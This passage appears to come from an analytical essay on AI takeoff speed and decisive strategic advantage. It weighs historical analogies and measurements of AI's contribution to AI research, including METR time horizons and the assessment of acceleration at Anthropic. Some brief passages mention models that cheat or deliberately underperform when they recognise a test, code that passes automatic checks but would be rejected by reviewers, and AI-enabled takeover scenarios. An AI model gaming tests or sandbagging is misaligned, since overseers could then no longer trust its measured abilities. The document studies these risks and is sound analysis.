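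This method could miss a hard takeoff. If AI made ten years of progress in one year, it would be nine years ahead of its trend, which is too small a jump for AI Impacts to count. Changes in the rate of progress may therefore be more relevant, and Grace found sharp ones in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of these, at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A jump in AI would be some reason to expect more fast progress, although Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. The pyramids also fit the pattern. The Pyramid of Djoser stood 62.5 metres tall, and within about a hundred years four more record-breaking pyramids had raised the record to 146.5 metres. Nobody then built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

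On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump each year, or 1% per decade. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. The 14% figure is a better guide to AI, because the yearly rate includes long periods in which almost nothing improved.

### Brains and economies

Two older arguments use much larger changes as precedents. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points to human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, yet people have landed on the Moon. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, evolution should have slowed as brains got better. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans only about 1.8 million. Brains also kept growing, although the human brain uses about a fifth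 of the body's energy. A more efficient brain could have shrunk and still done the same work, so the growth suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy.

The analogy has several weaknesses. Brains explain only part of the difference in power between people and chimpanzees, because people are also far more numerous and use language to pass on what they learn. AI systems already have much of that knowledge from training on human writing, so they cannot gain it again. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the things people excel at, such as science. A small change in brains could therefore bring large gains in these abilities, whereas AI developers pursue useful abilities directly and should find the easy gains earlier. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that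 the human case is "a sample size of one". Human evolution also took millions of years, so it is better evidence that intelligence can bring large returns than that AI would improve quickly.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that estimates of world economic output over two million years fit three periods of steady growth. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. In his model, it will double every 6.3 years once the change to industry is complete. Growth in each new period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before, and another change of that size would bring a doubling time of one to three weeks.

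Growth that fast would probably leave institutions no time to respond, but Hanson did not expect one project to capture it. He argued in *Outside View of Singularity* that the advantage of going first has shrunk with each new period. When groups could not share information, a useful discovery spread mainly because the people who had it displaced those who did not. Better communication let others copy discoveries, and trade made competitors depend on one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while the region as a whole gained much more on outsiders.

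Three periods are too few for a reliable forecast. Hanson wrote in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the earliest periods is "pretty poor". Another version of his model, with four periods, fits almost as well but gives possible doubling times from less than three weeks to four years. If the industrial period brought as much growth as one of the two before it, his preferred version implied that the next period should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a different long-run growth model, doubted that advanced mathematics adds much to a verbal debate when the data is so bad.

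Human evolution left one species far ahead of all the others, while industrial growth spread across many countries. Yudkowsky explained the difference by saying that human genes did not spread to chimpanzees, whereas knowledge crosses borders. China could grow at 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%, he argued, because China was importing knowledge that already existed. On this account, an AI project's lead depends heavily on how well it keeps its discoveries to itself. But Yudkowsky thought that very high returns could make sharing irrelevant. If a simple trick produced superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to find the same trick in that time.

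### The nuclear monopoly and the industrial powers

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The American monopoly lasted just over four years, even though Soviet spies had worked inside the Manhattan Project, as Kokotajlo noted.

The monopoly did not give the United States control over its main rival. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. One reason is that American leaders did not try to use the bomb for conquest. The lead was also narrow, because the bomb could destroy a city but not occupy a country, and the first bombs were few and needed aircraft to deliver them. The lead did not build on itself either, because owning bombs did not make American scientists much faster at research. The Soviet Union could end the monopoly by building a single working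 bomb. A lead in AI could be broader and could build on itself, because the same systems might speed up research, manufacturing and military planning.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a country can have an extraordinary weapon four years before any other without ruling the world. It is much weaker evidence about whether the United States *could* have done so, because a country that had a decisive strategic advantage but didn't use it would look much like a country without one.

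How long a lead lasted in the Industrial Revolution depends on which countries are compared. Britain passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but Kokotajlo recounts that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. The industrial powers' lead over the rest of the world lasted much longer, and by 1910 a few of them had used it to take control of most of Africa and much of Asia. Kokotajlo thinks any one of the great powers could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted.

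The result was domination by several rival empires that kept one another in check. The lack of a singleton did not help the people they ruled. Most of the colonies became independent in the decades after 1945, while their former rulers were still far richer. A large lead in technology was therefore enough to gain control but not to keep it. But those empires depended on human soldiers and officials, and an AI that could do that work itself might be harder to remove.

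### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but argued that a single project could still dominate. Many people had taken the prediction to mean that none could. He argued that a great power 30 years ahead in the industrial era could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. The comparison is generous to Germany, whose tanks and aircraft would have needed fuel and parts that the world of 1910 could not easily supply.

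If change is 10 to 100 times faster, the 30-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could plausibly keep a lead of that length. He expected research to speed up far more than spying and leaks, and he noted that AI companies can go years without a profit, so the leader would not have to sell its discoveries. He estimated at least a 30% chance that such a takeoff would give one project a decisive strategic advantage.

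In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find 10 new ideas a year, so the project is three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 100 ideas a year and the project still has only 30 secrets, its lead falls to about four months, even though nothing has leaked.

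Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The projects' time gap also stays constant if each makes all its own progress. If 90% of the progress comes from public research, the time gap shrinks, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. For a project that produces only a small share of the progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

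After the correction, the conclusion is still possible, but it depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own. Kokotajlo now thought dominance was less likely the more widely progress was spread. He still thought a short lead would be enough if it survived. He also still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain the advantage. Such a company might gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism, without having to defeat it in a war. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could.

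### Base rates and copied researchers

Hanson argues that a sudden single winner is unlikely because it requires several rare things to happen together. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he lists technologies that advance in very large steps, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that most innovation comes in many small steps. But the three properties may not be independent. An AI that could do any researcher's job would improve many abilities at once, and it might make several large advances before outsiders noticed.

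In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected that past averages are a poor guide when the causes behind them change. Moore's law described chips designed by human engineers thinking at human speed, so he saw no reason to expect the same pace from minds that think a million times faster. Hanson warned that people usually find some reason to treat their own case as an exception, as many did during the dotcom boom. But he also gave a 25% to 50% chance that his own series of growth periods would not continue as before.

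AI researchers that a company could copy would have no historical precedent. Skilled people have always taken years to train, and nobody could turn one expert into a million overnight, so history is weak evidence about whether AI research could become a runaway process. A base rate can still provide a starting point. In 2008, Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Evidence strong enough to raise an estimate of 1% to 50% would raise an estimate of 10% to about 92%.

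History is more useful for the claims about rivals and control, because people and governments will still make many of the decisions, at least early in a takeoff. Even here, the ability to copy AI systems could change the outcome. The Soviet Union stole American secrets but still needed its own scientists and factories to build a bomb. A country that stole a finished AI system would also gain AI researchers, and could run as many copies of them as its chips allowed.

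## Experiments and public tests of AI's contribution to AI research

No earlier technology could do research by itself, so the most direct evidence on AI's feedback loop comes from measuring AI at work. Researchers outside the AI companies have timed people working with and without AI, given AI systems research problems to solve, and tracked each new public model's scores. Their results bear mainly on the claim that AI research can become a runaway process.

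### Uplift among software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, from software projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

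The models in that trial are long out of date, and the developers knew their own projects so well that AI had less to add. The result is now useful mainly for showing how badly people can misjudge uplift, the factor by which AI raises the speed or value of their work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models probably did make developers materially faster, but the method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Others ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

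Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2.

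One likely reason for the difference is that people choose different tasks when AI makes those tasks faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. If the dashboard was never worth a week's work, this large gain in speed produces only a small gain in value.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may include a disproportionate number of enthusiasts.

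Making researchers more productive also speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because research needs computing power too. The writer Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, far short of the speedup needed to compress years of progress into months. But these studies measure people working with AI, and a hard takeoff would come from AI that can do the research without them.

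### AI agents as researchers

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible. All entrants use the same hardware, so growth in computing power does not distort the results the way it distorts most estimates of software progress.

Contestants cut the record from 45 minutes to under three within a year of the contest's start in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much of the work. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that AI is doing the research unless someone separates the agents' ideas from the people's. Researchers classified the contributions this way in METR's *Notes* in April 2026. Separating the two will become harder as people use AI to prepare entries under their own names.

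METR has since given a low-budget version of the speedrun to new models, and METR (2026) lists it among five tasks for testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The speedrun suits AI agents because they can try hundreds of small changes and find out within minutes which ones work. But a change to a leading model may take weeks to evaluate, and a trick that helps a small model may not help a large one.

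In 2024, AI agents could already beat human experts on research problems with a clear measure of success when time was short. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested agents and 61 experts on seven problems in machine-learning research. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high. Models have improved a great deal since then. The test did not measure the ability to choose problems and decide how to score them, which people had done beforehand and which is often the harder part of research.

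### Judgement as a bottleneck

Models do worse when a computer cannot score the work. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated designs by recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

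Human reviewers can reject work that passes an automatic check. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. An AI system that trains on automatic checks gets much more practice at passing them than at producing work that an expert would accept.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a division of labour that fits these results. The company's agents carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people decide which ideas and results to pursue. If people keep making those decisions, the time they need for them will limit the speed of research.

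A company could rely less on judgement by testing every idea. This works in the NanoGPT speedrun, where a test takes minutes. But if a company has a thousand proposals from AI researchers and enough chips for only ten full-size experiments, its progress depends on which ten it picks. Poor judgement therefore makes the compute bottleneck worse.

The bottleneck in research judgement could also disappear quickly, because a company could run as many copies of a model with excellent judgement as its chips allowed. Rising scores on tests of judgement would therefore be stronger evidence of a coming hard takeoff than another record on a programming benchmark, which would also occur in a gradual takeoff.

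### Trends in public models

Time horizon, which Tadepalli used to estimate progress in capability, is the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the probability of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

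A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace an employee for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people who set the times were also new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

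A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI builds its index from 37 benchmarks, using a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. The same method can compare students who took different exams. If students who took both exams did worse on the second, the second was probably harder, and an examiner can adjust for this when comparing students who took only one. The index's units have no natural meaning, so it is more useful for detecting a change in the pace of progress than for measuring how much more capable a model has become.

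Both measures show faster progress since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated time horizons with a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post also reported that the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

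The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong if METR had tended to use stronger people on harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

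The measure may also exaggerate part of the speed-up. The statistician William Fithian analysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models had passed through the easier range by early 2025, so some of the fast growth just before then may reflect the choice of tasks. But horizons kept growing quickly afterwards, on tasks without this problem.

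The faster trend is weak evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development. In 2024, companies began using much more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons* gave this as a likely cause of the faster trend and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once such training used a large share of companies' computing power.

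By November 2026, METR's results showed neither the slowdown nor a clear further speed-up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a current doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to the estimates from the start of the year. Runaway feedback should eventually make each doubling shorter than the last.

Results at 80% reliability are less dramatic. Todd put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 hours for a 50% chance of success and one hour for an 80% chance. The one-hour figure was on or slightly below the existing trend. The difference matters for automating research because a project with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, will get through all ten only 11% of the time. An agent can repeat a failed step only if it can tell that the step failed.

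### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledged that the forecast already looked much too conservative, but noted that METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace.

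The interval was so wide because METR had few long tasks, and estimating the length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticized the estimates for earlier models, which depended heavily on 14 tasks. One or two more successes could raise a model's estimated horizon considerably, and AI companies were training their models on similar kinds of work. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

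METR added much longer tasks in its update of 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. But the human times behind this figure are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive.

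Longer tasks also tend to involve more choices that a computer cannot score. METR can ask experts to judge the results instead, but it has only a few such tasks, so it cannot yet say how fast models are improving at them. METR is also working on ways to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

These problems are worst for the models most relevant to the hard-takeoff claim. A time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes results only for public models. If a company used a much stronger model internally for months, the published trend would not include that model.

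### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam argued that AI was already helping to improve itself, but that the feedback was far too weak to run away. He expected very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

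In a loop of that strength, each gain in AI might lead to a further gain one fifth as large. An initial gain of 1 would then bring 0.2, then 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. If each further gain is only a tenth as large, the total is 1.11. In both cases AI contributes to its own progress, but the gains shrink toward zero unless people and new chips keep adding to them.

Naam supported this conclusion by claiming that real research is harder than benchmarks, that the data showed no signs of runaway acceleration, and that companies had to keep spending exponentially more to maintain the pace. Public trends mostly support his claim about acceleration, since time horizons grew at a roughly steady exponential rate in 2026. They give less support to his claim about spending. *METR Time Horizons* argues that progress sped up in 2024 without faster growth in the cost of computing power, because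 companies had found a more efficient way to train models.

Later evidence supports the claim about real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used new data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees gave to AI. Faisal reports that Naam found time horizons at 80% reliability of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

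Part of this gap comes from the choice of 80% reliability as the threshold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their horizon at 50% reliability is therefore probably hours rather than minutes. Real work also includes unclear or impossible tasks, an objection Naam himself lists. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

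Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real research would lag the benchmark trend by about 18 months. That would delay a takeoff without making it less likely. However, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If this continues, benchmark trends will become a worse and worse guide to AI research, but four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend.

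Naam's claim that there was no acceleration has held up less well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably mainly because AI is helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

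In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains why Naam and METR could reach different conclusions. Scores for public models alone fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared in spring 2026, followed by progress at the old rate. Todd had suggested that such a jump could come from an unusually large training run, or from Anthropic catching up after a slow period. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of newer, unreleased models rule out a single jump.

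The acceleration at Anthropic does not refute Naam's main conclusion. If each gain led to another half as large, AI would double the total gain, but the successive gains would still shrink toward zero. Runaway growth requires each speed-up to cause another at least as large, and we can't tell whether that is happening from a single estimate of the current pace. Naam wants Anthropic and other companies to publish internal data as detailed as OpenAI's so that outsiders can measure the strength of the feedback loop.

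## Measurements from inside AI companies

Outsiders have come closest to seeing such data at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mainly for analysing the data.

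The records covered models that Anthropic had not released, and METR could see the day when most employees gained access to them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) counts this among the most useful dates in the assessment. Trends based on public models miss employees' use of unreleased ones.

METR relied on scores that Anthropic supplied and did not test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could turn down requests and redact findings, and partway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable.

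### A doubled pace

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The finding may not apply to open-ended work such as choosing what to research.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

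That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what to assume about the difficulty of the tasks. A model that goes from solving 80% of a test to 90% has improved a great deal if the remaining tasks are far harder than the rest, but only a little if they are about as hard. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR thought most of these choices fitted the data about equally well. This uncertainty grows as models approach full marks, which is happening on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks.

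The estimate also depends on the starting point. If Anthropic made unusually slow progress before late 2025, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are misleading.

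A jump followed by a smaller acceleration would also fit, although the newest unreleased models make a jump on its own unlikely, as Mowshowitz argued. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong comments, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump when Claude Mythos appeared and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards, and found that this matched the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to learn to use the new model raised the multiple to 1.69. The slope is the better guide to the strength of the feedback because it keeps raising the index after the one-time jump.

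Time horizons are another reason for caution. According to dprkay, a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If the index's slope doubles, time horizons should therefore take half as long to double. METR's public results, which cover all developers, showed no clear change of that kind in 2026.

### AI's share of the speed-up

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would then make progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past.

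Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for AI's share of the acceleration, but METR could state that it was confident training compute had not begun to grow faster. Compute kept growing as before, but growth at the old rate cannot explain an acceleration. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. But hiring, too, would explain the acceleration only if Anthropic had begun to recruit faster or to recruit better people.

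New training methods can also make a capability index rise faster, as reinforcement learning probably did in 2024. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its main estimate assumes one faster rate for all of the following year. If both are right, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other factors faded. The true rate may instead have risen during the year. dprkay guesses that it was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently.

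Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, but one researcher described a plausible way AI could have contributed. In this account, people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI's help they now try far more ideas. They still choose the experiments themselves. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

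*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a limit may not be noticeable until a company gets near it. If a shortage of chips for experiments capped progress at four times the old pace, a company working at twice the old pace might hardly notice.

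Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly argues that the doubled pace counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. It does not test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. It also does not show how many of the new algorithms work only because training runs keep getting larger.

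### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra begins with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If chips and algorithms each used to add two doublings of effective compute a year, doubling the overall pace means going from four doublings a year to eight. Chips still add two, so algorithms have to add six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the old progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step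 assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, which is consistent with METR's finding.

Cotra then estimates how much labour it takes to improve algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast. The estimate assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is exactly 1 (a Cobb-Douglas model). Under these assumptions, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so the faster improvement requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

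The answer depends heavily on this assumption. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power contributes about two thirds of research progress. With that figure, the required labour would be 8 to 27 times the old amount. If σ is above 1, less labour would be enough. If σ is close to zero, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace, so the speed-up must have had another cause.

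Cotra's final step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a company used to double its research staff every year, which was just enough to offset the growing difficulty. If its algorithms now improve three times as fast, it uses up the easy ideas three times as fast, so its labour has to double three times a year. Hiring still provides one of those doublings, and AI has to provide the other two. The uplift from AI must therefore double every six months to sustain the new pace. An uplift of 5 would have to reach 10 half a year later. Cotra concludes that the uplift at Anthropic may now be about 10, but says it could be substantially more or less.

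An uplift of 10 in this sense is worth more than ten times as many staff. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten people working for one day usually achieve less than one person working for ten days, because they have to coordinate and some tasks must wait for others.

The required uplift is very sensitive to the measured pace. If chips and algorithms are equally important, a pace of 1.3 (the low figure that would not have surprised METR) requires an uplift of only 2.6, a pace of 1.7 (the figure Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI) requires about 6, and a pace of 3 requires 25. These uplifts make no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

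Cotra notes that the estimate fits what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls in October, they reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Respondents to METR's own survey reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in value, so the agreement between 10 and 12 may be a coincidence.

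Anthropic's earlier staff surveys had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed one used in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. When staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter test of whether Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, without AI and without tiring. Redwood Research thought such indifference very unlikely.

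### From lines of code to uplift

Another way to estimate uplift is to measure how much code researchers write. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the shared codebase per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

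In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much more research an eightfold increase in code could represent (Kwa 2026). He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and that AI gave them no help with the other half. If coding and other work combine as labour and experiments do in Cotra's model, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

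The uplift barely changes with σ, here the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, because researchers can move their time to whichever kind of work is limiting their progress. If σ is 0.5, extra code is of little use without extra thinking, so researchers would cut coding to about 17% of their time. To still produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make them 23 times as fast at coding, and their uplift would be 2.7. If σ is 2, they would spend about 83% of their time coding, at nearly five times the old speed, and their uplift would be 2.9.

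The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83, Kwa's middle value, leaves a 4.4-fold rise and lowers the uplift to 2.1. If half the remaining code does nothing for research, the uplift falls to about 1.5. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is useful because it has become more enjoyable. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagreed.

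Later figures give more reason to doubt the value of a line of code. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Under Kwa's formula, that increase implies an uplift of 6.7. If that were right, researchers' uplift would have more than doubled in one quarter. It seems at least as likely that the average line of code became less valuable.

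Kwa's estimate and Cotra's are closer than they look, because Kwa used data from the spring and counted only help with coding. In Cotra's model, an uplift of 2.8 makes algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. The two estimates are compatible if AI's contribution grew severalfold between spring and autumn. Such growth would be stronger evidence of feedback than either estimate alone, but the comparison combines two rough models that use different data.

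### Activity and progress

Code volume measures activity, as do most of the figures that AI companies publish. It can rise a lot without leading to better models.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The estimate also measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much Claude speeds up progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would go about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude mainly leads tasks that weren't delaying other work.

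OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not increase as quickly. It also reported that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts how long the agents run, whether or not they discover anything.

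In November, OpenAI published a second account, which divides its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code, the number of experiments and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. Only the index measures how good the resulting models are.

The same account contains some evidence against a large speed-up. Grendel1209 (2026) observes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor had grown about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a large gain too.

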